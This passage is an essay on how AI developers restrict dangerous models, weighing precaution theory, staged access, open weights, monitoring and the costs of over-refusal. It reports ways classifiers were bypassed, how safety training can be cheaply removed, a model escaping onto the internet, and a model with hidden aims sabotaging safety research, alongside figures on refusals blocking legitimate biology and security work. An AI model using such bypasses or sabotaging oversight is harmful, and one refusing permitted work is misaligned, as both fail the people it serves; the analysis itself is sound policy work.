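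*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. This means withholding a model that hasn't been released, but it would also mean keeping a model available if people have used it for months. Keeping it available may be the less reversible choice if attackers are using it to steal data. A developer should therefore ask whether it could recover more easily from restricting the model or from leaving it available, regardless of which is the status quo.

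Restrictions can cause permanent losses too. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs only one way. A hospital might suffer an attack during the three months of testing because its security staff could not use the model. If restricting first caused a permanent loss of 50 units, the break-even probability for the less burdensome restriction would rise from 0.3% to about 5%.

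How much a developer can learn while it waits also matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Randall's proposal that a precaution should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat. The more evidence it is likely to produce, the less evidence a decision-maker should need before adopting it. This favours staged access over withholding a model completely, because vetted users can report what the model does on real systems.

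### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Philosophers and lawyers have debated similar questions for decades under the name of the precautionary principle. The weak form of the principle holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, applies this to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and limits it to cost-effective measures.

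Sunstein considers the weak form sensible but close to a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before they act. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks it has more content, because it excludes any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. Restricting models only after a declaration seems to be such a rule, since the evidence on biological weapons can stay ambiguous for as long as a model is in use. The weak form therefore counts against always waiting for a declaration, but it does not specify which restriction a developer should choose or how much evidence each one needs.

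Strong forms of the principle require action and often put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Sunstein defines the strong form as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. He also cites Richard Stewart's distinction between versions that prohibit an activity whose risk is uncertain and versions that require the best available technology for it. In both, whoever proposes the activity can avoid the requirement by showing that it poses no appreciable risk. Anthropic's 2025 rule was closer to the technology version, because it let the company release a model whose risk was uncertain if it used stronger safeguards.

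Sunstein's main objection is that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders. If the developer releases it to everyone, criminals may use it to break into hospitals. If the developer withholds it, criminals with another tool may find flaws that the hospitals could have repaired. If only vetted defenders get it, someone may steal their access, and smaller organisations outside the programme stay exposed. The strong form rules out all three options because each carries a possible risk of serious harm.

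Some defenders of the principle reply that people should judge a precaution by the danger it is meant to address. A doctor who gives antibiotics before surgery is being cautious about infection, even though heavy use breeds resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this because there is no good reason to leave a plausible and serious harm out of the decision. The same criticism would apply to a developer that considered only what attackers could do with its model.

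Another reply is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel answers that a regulation is an act by the government, so any harm it causes is also harm the government has caused. The reply seems to work better for a developer, because releasing a model is an act and withholding it is closer to an omission. It might therefore give a developer a moral reason to withhold a model without giving a regulator the same reason to require it.

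### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the strong form to cases where it is most plausible. He starts from the maximin rule, which is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In general this is far too cautious, so he adds four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

- Nobody knows the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
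- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

A filter on instructions for making biological weapons comes close to meeting all four conditions. The probabilities are very uncertain and the worst outcome is unacceptable but realistic, while most users gain nothing from the blocked instructions. Withholding the cyber model from everyone falls much further short, because defenders would lose something they care about a great deal. It also does not guarantee an acceptable minimum, since attackers with another tool could still cause a disaster. Giving access to vetted defenders keeps more of the benefit and so comes closer to meeting the conditions, but it does not guarantee an acceptable minimum either.

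An invented example shows how much the maximin rule's recommendation depends on the options and numbers. The figures are in units of harm, so lower is better.

| Option | If attackers lack a comparable tool | If attackers already have one |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 50 | 10 |
| Vetted defenders only | 15 | 12 |
| Withhold from everyone | 0 | 40 |

The maximin rule selects releasing the model only to vetted defenders, because the worst outcome of that option is 15 units of harm. If vetting were impossible, the rule would select withholding the model, which could do up to 40 units of harm, over releasing it to everyone, which could do up to 50. But if withholding the model from defenders could do 55 units of harm instead of 40, the rule would then select release to everyone.

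Some authors base the precautionary principle on minimax regret instead. This rule means choosing the option that would, at worst, fall least far short of the best choice in hindsight. In the revised example without vetting, general release could be 50 units worse than the best choice and withholding only 45, so minimax regret favors withholding. Steel argues that the precautionary principle cannot consist of two rules with contradictory recommendations.

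Steel also thinks that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy, because several other rules would recommend the same precaution when those conditions are met. For example, the simple probability rule also favours the filter on weapons instructions, because C is low and L is high. Steel describes the conditions more strictly than the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. In his version, the precaution must have very little downside and be sure to prevent the catastrophe, and hardly any AI restriction could meet that standard.

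*There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single rule can capture precaution. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, nevertheless observe that a version limited to possible catastrophes is gaining supporters. For AI, such a version would give developers a good reason to adopt a few light restrictions against the worst misuse, but little guidance on more burdensome ones.

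### Steel's two requirements

Steel's own version of the precautionary principle allows the precaution, the harm and the required evidence to vary from case to case, but the precaution must be proportionate to the threat. He divides proportionality into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less burdensome of the consistent precautions.

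Suppose a developer adopts the rule "if a decision might lead to serious harm, don't make it". Releasing the cyber model might lead to serious harm, but so might withholding it. The rule forbids both, so it fails the consistency requirement. Suppose the developer instead requires strong test evidence of serious harm before ruling out a decision, and it has seen the model break into well-protected systems in tests. It could then limit those functions to vetted defenders, unless it has equally strong evidence that this limit would itself cause serious harm. If a monitored trial with wider access would prevent as much misuse, the efficiency requirement favours the trial.

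This answers Sunstein's objection when the evidence is stronger on one side, which is the usual situation according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the conflict remains when the evidence is about equal. If attackers already had a comparable tool and were using it on organisations outside the programme, the same standard of evidence would count against the limit. The developer would then have to admit more defenders or find another precaution. Steel's requirements mean that anyone who proposes a restriction must hold its dangers to the same standard as the model's, but they do not settle how much harm to accept.

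### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The rule for restricting a model seems to have the absurd consequence that people could obtain any restriction they liked by imagining a large enough disaster. Suppose someone claims that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a trillion units of harm in a month. With e at 0.6, a restriction would prevent 600 units on average, so the rule would justify almost any cost.

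Petrenko and McArthur accept part of this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the probability of a very great harm becomes almost irrelevant as long as the harm is scientifically plausible. The usual reply is that a bare possibility isn't enough. Hopster, writing about decisions under climate uncertainty, finds that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree that it applies only to realistic threats. Resnik, according to the same encyclopedia, looks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as precedent or a good explanation of how it could happen. OpenAI had this kind of support for its concern about Astra, which had broken into a hardened browser, but there is no such support for a story in which a chatbot ends the world without explaining how.

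Collman and colleagues would object that the worst dangers may be ones nobody has thought of, and that developers' frameworks largely ignore these. This is a fair reason for general measures, such as securing the weights and monitoring every capable model, but a poor reason to restrict one model rather than another, because an unspecified danger applies to all of them. Also, nobody can estimate what share of an unspecified harm a given restriction would prevent.

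Restricting a model also carries a tiny chance of disaster. A withheld model might have found a flaw that would let someone shut down a power grid, or helped researchers stop an epidemic. If people count remote disasters from release, they must also count those from restriction, and without evidence they have no reason to think disasters from release are more likely. A minimum standard of evidence excludes the most far-fetched scenarios on both sides. Steel points out that this does not settle the decision, because the dangers of the precaution may also meet the standard.

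None of this justifies ignoring every small probability. Sunstein thinks a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention, and he objects to huge spending on one-in-a-billion risks only where the harm would not be truly catastrophic. Whether the estimate rests on evidence that could change it matters more than how small it is. A 1% estimate based on tests would fall if the model failed a harder test despite serious efforts to elicit the capability, and the developer could then lift the restriction. An estimate based only on the size of the imagined disaster would stay the same whatever the tests showed, so it could justify a permanent restriction.

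## Matching the restriction to the strength of the evidence

A developer that acts on a predicted risk can usually choose among several restrictions. In a graduated response, each more severe restriction requires stronger evidence or greater expected harm. The developer can start with a mild restriction while the evidence is weak, then tighten or relax it as results come in.

### The available restrictions

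The table runs roughly from the least burdensome restriction to the most burdensome. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Restriction | Harm it addresses | How fast it can start | Whether the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing and notice to government | None directly, but others can prepare | Notice in a day, tests in days to months | Little to undo |
| Closer monitoring | Misuse, and unauthorised actions by the model | Days, if the system exists | Yes |
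| Stronger security for weights and test environments | Theft, and agents escaping from tests | Days for basic isolation, years for the strongest protection | Yes, though there is rarely a reason to |
| Classifiers on narrow topics | Misuse in one field | Months to build, minutes to switch on | Yes |
| Staged access for vetted users | Misuse by everyone else | Days if a vetting programme exists, otherwise months | Yes, by widening access |
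| Withholding a function | Misuse of that function | The same day | Yes |
| Withholding the model | All misuse by outside users | The same day, before release | Yes, but users have lost the time |
| Pausing training | Accidents during training, and further growth in ability | The same day | Yes, but the developer has lost the time |

Notifying the government about a model does not prevent harm by itself. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists it as good practice to notify the government when a model reaches a risk threshold, and again before deployment, once the developer has checked the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues (2025) would extend notification to models that a company uses only internally. At the time, the American and British government institutes tested models only before external release, so a dangerous capability in an internal model could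 have surprised officials.

Monitoring can start quickly. The day after OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it announced that it was monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, so it presumably had most of the monitoring system already. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert a security team, which can interrupt the work. Anthropic also runs some monitors after a conversation is over. These can use more computing power and catch more misuse, but they cannot stop a reply already sent.

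Security against the most capable attackers takes longest to build, and Clymer and colleagues expect it to require years of work. Classifiers also need preparation. Anthropic trained its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 on artificial examples of prohibited requests, clearly harmless requests, and permissible requests related to the danger. The last kind teaches a classifier which requests it should not block. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the company aims to strengthen the classifiers against it within days to weeks.

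Restrictions address different dangers, so the most burdensome one does not always give the most protection. Withholding a model from the public does nothing to prevent its theft, and pausing training does nothing to prevent misuse of a model already on sale. A developer should therefore identify the danger before choosing among the restrictions that reduce it. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 because a model had reached the internet. It resumed after cutting off its models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Isolating the models addressed the same danger as the pause while allowing training to continue.

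### How costs set the grades

The restriction in the earlier example cost 1 unit a month and prevented 60% of a monthly harm of 50. Call it the light measure, and add a severe one that costs 10 and prevents 90%. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the expected monthly gain from each is:

light measure: 0.6 × 50 × p − 1 = 30p − 1

severe measure: 0.9 × 50 × p − 10 = 45p − 10

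The light measure is worthwhile when p is above 3.3%, as before. The severe measure is better than doing nothing when p is above 10/45, or 22%, but the developer could use the light measure instead. Compared with the light measure, the severe one prevents another 15 units of harm if the model has crossed the threshold, and causes another 9 units of loss whether or not it has. The severe measure is therefore better than the light one only when p is above 9/15, or 60%.

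| Probability of a crossing | Gain from the light measure | Gain from the severe measure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.7 | −9.6 | Neither |
| 10% | 2 | −5.5 | Light |
| 30% | 8 | 3.5 | Light |
| 60% | 17 | 17 | Equal |
| 80% | 23 | 26 | Severe |

Between 22% and 60%, a supporter of the severe measure could truthfully claim that it does more good than harm, and it would still be the wrong choice. Each step up has to justify its own extra cost:

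move up when p > extra cost ÷ extra harm prevented if the model has crossed

When a good intermediate measure is available, stronger evidence is needed to justify the severe one. If staged access cost 4 units and prevented 75% of the harm, it would be better than the light measure when the probability that the model had crossed the threshold was above 40%. The severe measure would be better than staged access only when that probability was above 80%. If staged access prevented 80% of the harm at the same cost, the severe measure would not be worth its extra cost even if the model had certainly crossed. Developers therefore have a good reason to build the vetting programmes for staged access before they need them.

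The grades also depend on the harm. If the harm were 500 units a month instead of 50, and only the two original measures were available, the severe measure would be better than the light one above 6%. The same test result could therefore justify adding a filter for one danger and withholding the model for another.

The light measure may also work less well than its developer hopes. If new jailbreaks cut the share of harm it prevents from 60% to 20%, the severe measure becomes the better choice at a probability of about 26% instead of 60%. The developer would then be right to tighten the restriction, even without learning anything new about the model's abilities. Anthropic's decision to hold back some models in November 2026 because its classifiers were not good enough fits this pattern.

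### How staged access works

OpenAI's programme for giving security workers fuller access to its models began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to prove that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Since August the programme, called Daybreak, has had a Blue tier for defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and a Red tier for authorised attacks that test a system's defences.

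An individual who wants Blue access must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, which makes the account harder to steal. OpenAI also considers the applicant's intended use and whether the work would help cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Red access requires stronger checks and is normally available only to organisations. Business Today's *OpenAI makes GPT 5.6 cyber less restricted for trusted cybersecurity researchers* reports that users of GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work and available only through Red, also sign a legal statement that their use is authorised.

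The Blue and Red tiers give access to very different capabilities. OpenAI tested its models on sensitive requests, such as building a chain of attacks or getting past a login. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the version for Blue users completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Blue removes obstacles to defensive work but gives almost no help with these attacks, so admitting the wrong person to Blue is a much less serious mistake than admitting the wrong company to Red.

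Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass their access to customers. An administrator must enable the extra functions for particular staff or projects. On newer models, the user must also switch them on for each request. OpenAI has added automatic review in Codex, its programming tool, and told users in August that it planned more monitoring.

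OpenAI can revoke Blue access, for example when a user removes the required security key, and the user must then repeat the identity check. The verification process has also had at least one technical fault. After correcting it, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts and invited their owners to reapply, without promising to restore access. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. A programme that decides who may use important defensive tools should have a better appeals process.

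Anthropic built a narrower system for Claude Opus 4. The company exempted organisations from particular classifiers if it already had a relationship with them and had checked that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage policy. It kept monitoring them and could switch the classifiers back on if it saw misuse or work outside the agreed purpose. This kind of exemption suits a biology laboratory that needs access to one blocked subject, because Anthropic does not have to train a separate model for it.

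Staged access should widen as evidence comes in, but this can take longer than the developer first suggests. On September 1, OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber functions from a small group of testers to Blue users. In late November, Blue users could still use Astra only with its standard safeguards, and reduced refusals required Red. OpenAI was working on the extension but had not published what evidence would be enough. It may have good reasons for the delay, but without a stated test, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is being cautious or neglecting the extension.

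OpenAI has moved faster with more specialised models. In November it gave GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to selected Red customers and planned to include all approved Red customers within weeks. At the same time it opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to the whole tier, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Most vetted users therefore have the older model while OpenAI learns from a few customers before giving more of them the newer one.

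Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want public bodies rather than developers to run such tiers. The learning tier would contain deliberately limited models that anyone could use and download. The exploration tier would require registration and identity checks, which would be stricter for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, through an interface that records their use and can cut off their access. An independent body would judge each model on its abilities, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and place it in the highest tier that any of these indicates.

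Under the proposal, if a developer has not yet shown that a model meets the safety requirements of its tier, the body may place the model one tier higher until the developer supplies the evidence. This is a mild precaution, because people with a good reason to use the model can still apply. But setting the tier by the highest of four judgments will produce many false alarms. If each judgment placed one harmless model in ten too high, and the mistakes were independent, about 34% of harmless models would get too high a tier.

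### Open weights

Nearly every measure in a graduated response depends on the developer still controlling the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot monitor users of the downloaded copies, add a classifier, remove someone's access or withdraw the model, so it has to take any precautions before release.

A model's refusals tend not to last once the model is published. Toh and Jain cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from Meta's open model Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. A developer therefore learns little about the versions other people will make by testing only the published model. Before publishing, it should try to remove the safeguards itself and test the resulting model. Toh and Jain treat this as the test that matters for any open release.

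The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which became popular largely by publishing its model weights, set conditions for publishing them in December 2026, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. It sorts models into three levels for each kind of danger, according to Inc. Russia's report (2026). DeepSeek can publish a model that is weaker than the best open models after its standard checks. A model that equals or beats the best open models but trails the leading closed ones needs further assessment and an internal ethics committee's approval, and DeepSeek may publish it in stages. If a model matches the leading closed systems in even one dangerous field, DeepSeek must show a sufficient safety margin before it publishes the weights. If it cannot, it may delay the release, publish a different version or limit particular abilities.

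DeepSeek decides whether to publish a model's weights separately from whether to offer the model through its website and API, the interface that lets other software use the model. This separation is the most useful part of the policy because the company can sell access to a model while it studies how people use it, and publish the weights later if the evidence is good.

The levels are easier to criticise because they compare a model with other models rather than with a fixed level of danger. This makes some sense, since withholding a model prevents little harm when attackers can already download one just as good. But each open release raises the baseline for judging the next. If closed models stay ahead, several companies could take turns releasing slightly better open models and together make a dangerous ability freely available without any of them reaching the top level.

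Outsiders would also struggle to check the safety margin. Actualno's Bulgarian-language report (2026) quotes the policy as requiring a margin that DeepSeek documents internally. It also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

Alibaba and Tencent have instead released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks. This withholds the ability from everyone, including people who download the model. It could work better than refusals if the ability is missing rather than hidden. A skilled team could help test this by trying to restore the ability through further training.

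The case against restricting open weights is still substantial. Published weights let people keep confidential data on their own machines, adapt a model to neglected languages and examine it independently. A 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, which Toh and Jain cite, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor the models and act later. That was reasonable advice for the models of 2024, but acting later can affect only models whose weights are still unpublished.

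### What a provisional restriction should state

A developer should write down how a precautionary restriction will end before it imposes one. Here is how it might do so for an invented model that helps with cybersecurity:

- **Trigger:** The model built working attacks on 9 of 20 recently disclosed browser flaws. The developer had set the mark at 6 before the test.
- **Scope:** Only vetted defenders may use the model to write attacks. Everyone keeps its other functions.
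- **Decision-maker:** The head of safety imposes the limit. A board committee and an outside reviewer decide on any extension.
- **Review date:** 60 days after the start.
- **Evidence that would lift it:** Outside testers, using a version without refusals and the best available tools, fail to break into any of ten hardened systems chosen beforehand. Alternatively, the safeguards stop a team of skilled attackers for 30 days.
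- **Evidence that would tighten it:** The model breaks into two or more of the ten systems without human help. The developer then withholds the whole model from outside users.
- **If the evidence stays ambiguous:** The limit continues for another 60 days. After that, the developer replaces it with a classifier on requests for attacks.

The developer could lift this restriction if the model turns out to be weaker than feared or if the safeguards turn out to be strong enough. Developers have more control over the safeguards. OpenAI used a safeguard condition in August 2026, when it paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Each project could restart once it met them, whatever the tests later showed about the model.

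Developers most often leave out the ambiguous case, although it may be the most likely. In this example, the result would be ambiguous if the model broke into exactly one of the ten systems. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, for instance, has a clear scope and a review in January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the company has not said publicly what progress on safety would satisfy it, so outsiders cannot predict the outcome of the review.

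A restriction's scope needs as much care as its end date. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic took both models offline to comply. The order applied to only some users, but everyone lost access, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign nationals from other users.

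### Automatic expiry or restriction until cleared

A restriction with automatic expiry ends on a set date unless someone renews it. Anyone who wants to keep it must find new evidence, and it can't last for years just because nobody was responsible for ending it. Automatic expiry matters most when the evidence may never become clear, as with biological uplift.

If a restriction has a fixed end date, a developer can wait for it to expire and test as little as possible. Some studies also take longer than any reasonable term. A 90-day restriction would have expired long before Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial.

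Restricting a model until someone clears it, as Anthropic's 2025 rule did, gives the developer a reason to test well and quickly. But if no test ever clears the model, the restriction becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should be.

The two-measure example suggests using both rules. Suppose a developer imposes the severe measure when the probability of a crossing is 70%, and further tests lower it to 30%. The severe measure no longer justifies its extra burden, but the light one is still well worth having. Severe restrictions should therefore expire unless new evidence supports them, and the developer should then fall back to a lighter one, which can stay until someone clears the model. Restrictions on publishing weights should be an exception and not expire automatically, because the developer could not undo the release if later evidence points to a crossing.

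Amodei has proposed a fixed waiting period to address one danger, AI that speeds up the development of its own successors. Scripps News reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary from Freedom Bunker, reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The waiting period applies to every new model that advances the frontier, so nobody has to show that a particular model is dangerous.

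Two details of the proposal need more work. Anthropic's own waiting period exempts safety research, which lets useful work continue. But Clymer and colleagues warn that a model with hidden aims might sabotage such research, so the exemption should probably cover only work that people check closely. The power to extend the term also needs limits. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder whose criticism Freedom Bunker relays, objects that Amodei's plan for controlling AI includes no way to control the officials. Requiring new evidence for each extension and capping the number of extensions would partly answer this objection.

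### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgment

According to the UK government's 2023 document, a fixed threshold should rest on specific observations, so that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. Developers can then plan their response in advance and act as soon as a model meets the threshold, and outsiders can check whether they did. A fixed threshold also limits motivated reasoning shortly before an important launch.

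The same document says that developers probably cannot write enough such rules, because the science of testing is too young for predefined tests to detect every known risk reliably. It suggests that developers also consider unexpected results, expert forecasts and information from other companies. DeepSeek's policy, as quoted by Actualno, likewise bases its red lines mainly on expert judgment. A company that followed only its written tests would have no grounds to act on a danger they did not cover, and it could tune a model to score just below the threshold.

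Relying on officials' judgment has its own problems, as the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed. OpenAI limited the model to customers whom the Trump administration approved. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Officials who decide case by case can consider facts that no rule anticipated. But applicants cannot know what would be enough for approval, and a refused company cannot easily show that officials treated it unfairly. OpenAI accepted the process as a temporary step but, O'Brien reports, said it should not become "the long-term default".

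Rules seem better than expert judgment for deciding when a developer must act and when it must review the decision, because the main dangers there are delay and wishful thinking. Experts need more freedom to interpret mixed results. If they see a danger that no rule covers, they should be able to impose a restriction at once, provided that they publish their reasons and the restriction expires within weeks unless someone who did not impose it agrees to extend it.

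## What false alarms and late action cost

A developer that restricts a harmless model keeps people from using it for useful work and gains little or no safety, but one that acts too late may have a dangerous model in use before its safeguards are ready. Any rule for restricting models has to weigh these two errors with incomplete evidence. Developers have measured how often their safeguards block requests and how much computing power those safeguards use. Almost nobody has measured the value of the blocked work, and there is no reliable estimate of the harm that restrictions have prevented.

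### Refusals and computing

The most detailed published figures are for the classifiers Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier that checks the user's request and another that checks the model's answer as it appears. Together they raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

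The strongest evidence of protection comes from an earlier prototype, which refused requests far more often than the version described above. Human testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype and found no jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. The later version was tested against automated attacks instead and refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

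A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past such a system by scattering a forbidden question through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer. They built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. Their final version saves computing by first running a lightweight check on the model's internal activity and sending only about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier.

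| System | Share of real requests refused | Computing used (previous system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 0.073% | 100 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage classifier | 0.036% | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The final version refused 0.050% of requests during a month-long trial on real traffic, only slightly less than the 0.073% for the previous system in the table. The 0.38% in the first paper is not directly comparable, because it comes from a different model and different traffic. The saving in computing is much larger. If the previous system still added about a quarter to the computing needed to run a model, the final version would add just under 1%. The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker, since the four rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries.

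OpenAI's monitoring uses much more computing. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing as the work it covered, though the share varied a good deal between jobs. At that rate, a company that monitored 60 of every 100 units of its computing would need another 12 units for the monitoring. OpenAI may find it hard to repeat Anthropic's savings, because its system already starts with a check that uses little computing and passes only suspicious cases to checks that use more. OpenAI has since extended similar monitoring to everything the released Astra does with tools, which it says has a "significant compute cost".

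### The work that biologists and defenders lose

A low overall refusal rate can still include a high rate for a few professions. Suppose the classifiers refuse 0.05% of all requests, and professional biology makes up 0.1% of requests but half of all refusals. The classifiers would then block a quarter of professional biology requests.

The burden is heavier in tests written for biology. *BioTIER* (2026) gives models one set of requests that they should refuse and another that they should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the first set, with 96.4%, but scored only 76.3% on the second, about 20 points below many other models. Most of this loss came from requests close to the boundary with dangerous work rather than from plainly harmless biology. A student would probably seldom notice the loss, but it could affect a virologist, who may work near that boundary every day.

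A refusal rate reveals little by itself, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect record on dangerous requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers 19 models, therefore also uses Youden's J. This is usually the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. *RefusalBench* also notes that developers who claim to have reduced false refusals in science have no shared evidence to support the claim.

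Claude Fable 5's safeguards placed the heaviest known burden on biologists. Anthropic launched the model in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A weaker model answered the blocked requests, so users still got some help. Even after the August update, Anthropic did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development. Biologists had complained about earlier models too. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who described using frontier AI for bioengineering in May as a daily experience "of frustration".

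Security researchers have similar complaints. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude had blocked a researcher's sessions on developing exploits, the working attacks that show a flaw is real. Claude could then reject a harmless follow-up because of something earlier in the conversation, so the researcher had to start again. Anthropic acknowledged that its new protections might flag legitimate defensive work and offered a form for requesting an exemption. Such reports show that the problem exists, but they don't measure how much defensive work the safeguards stop as a share of the total.

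Anthropic's Fable and Mythos pairs give a rough measure of how much safeguards reduce performance, because the two versions differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable's stricter safeguards seem to have lowered its score by about 5 points, even though a weaker model took over when they intervened. The next pair differed by only 0.7 points on a test of scientific research tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The two tests are too different to show whether the safeguards' effect on performance has shrunk.

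Nobody has measured the benefit in a comparable way. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which users had hidden the purpose of biological research or evaded Anthropic's regional limits, and it blocked multiple accounts. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that some of this work may have involved gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The cases suggest that people do try to evade the safeguards, but they do not show how many attacks would have followed without the safeguards, so nobody can calculate the harm prevented per researcher blocked.

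### What is wasted when the alarm is wrong

Precautions have drawbacks even when the alarm is justified. OpenAI's doubt about Astra, which could break into hardened systems, proved justified, but protecting against the model still meant delaying it and paying for extra monitoring. OpenAI expected the safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. It also acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber functions would prevent some legitimate defensive work, Axios reported.

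If the model had been harmless, the delay and the blocked work would have brought no benefit. The better-isolated test environments and what the engineers learned about their classifiers would still have been useful for later models. Most of what users lose in a false alarm therefore brings no benefit, but some of the developer's engineering work remains useful.

The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is probably the best public example of a restriction that disrupted users for little benefit. The US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws and every one could write the same demonstration, according to its *Redeploying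 Fable 5* (2026). Users had no access to Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1.

This alarm was about a jailbreak, and nobody doubted that the underlying model was very capable. Anthropic also has an interest in calling the bypass minor. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, which is consistent with the bypass having been either serious or minor. But if Anthropic's tests are right, people could have got the same help elsewhere, and the shutdown prevented almost no harm from the bypass.

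Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that security researchers also feared defenders would lose ground to attackers, since Chinese developers and government-backed hackers would keep using similar tools. One researcher, Katie Moussouris, argued that no fix was possible without making the model less useful for defence. Anthropic's fix, a new classifier, flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which supports her argument at least in part.

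### Who bears the costs

The developer itself pays for computing, loses time to delays, and may fall behind rivals, so it has good reason to limit these losses. Blocked work hurts users, and the developer notices this mainly through complaints and lost sales. A large customer can complain effectively, but a small laboratory may give up on the task.

Programmes for vetted users help larger organisations more than small ones. A bank's security department has staff to complete an application and a legal identity that is easy to check, while a freelance researcher may have neither. Smaller teams also have fewer alternatives. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, considers it unrealistic for most security teams to build and run their own frontier-class model. It calls the work they lose to refusals a "safety penalty" and advises them to track their refusal rates.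 Published rates from many organisations would fill a large gap in the evidence.

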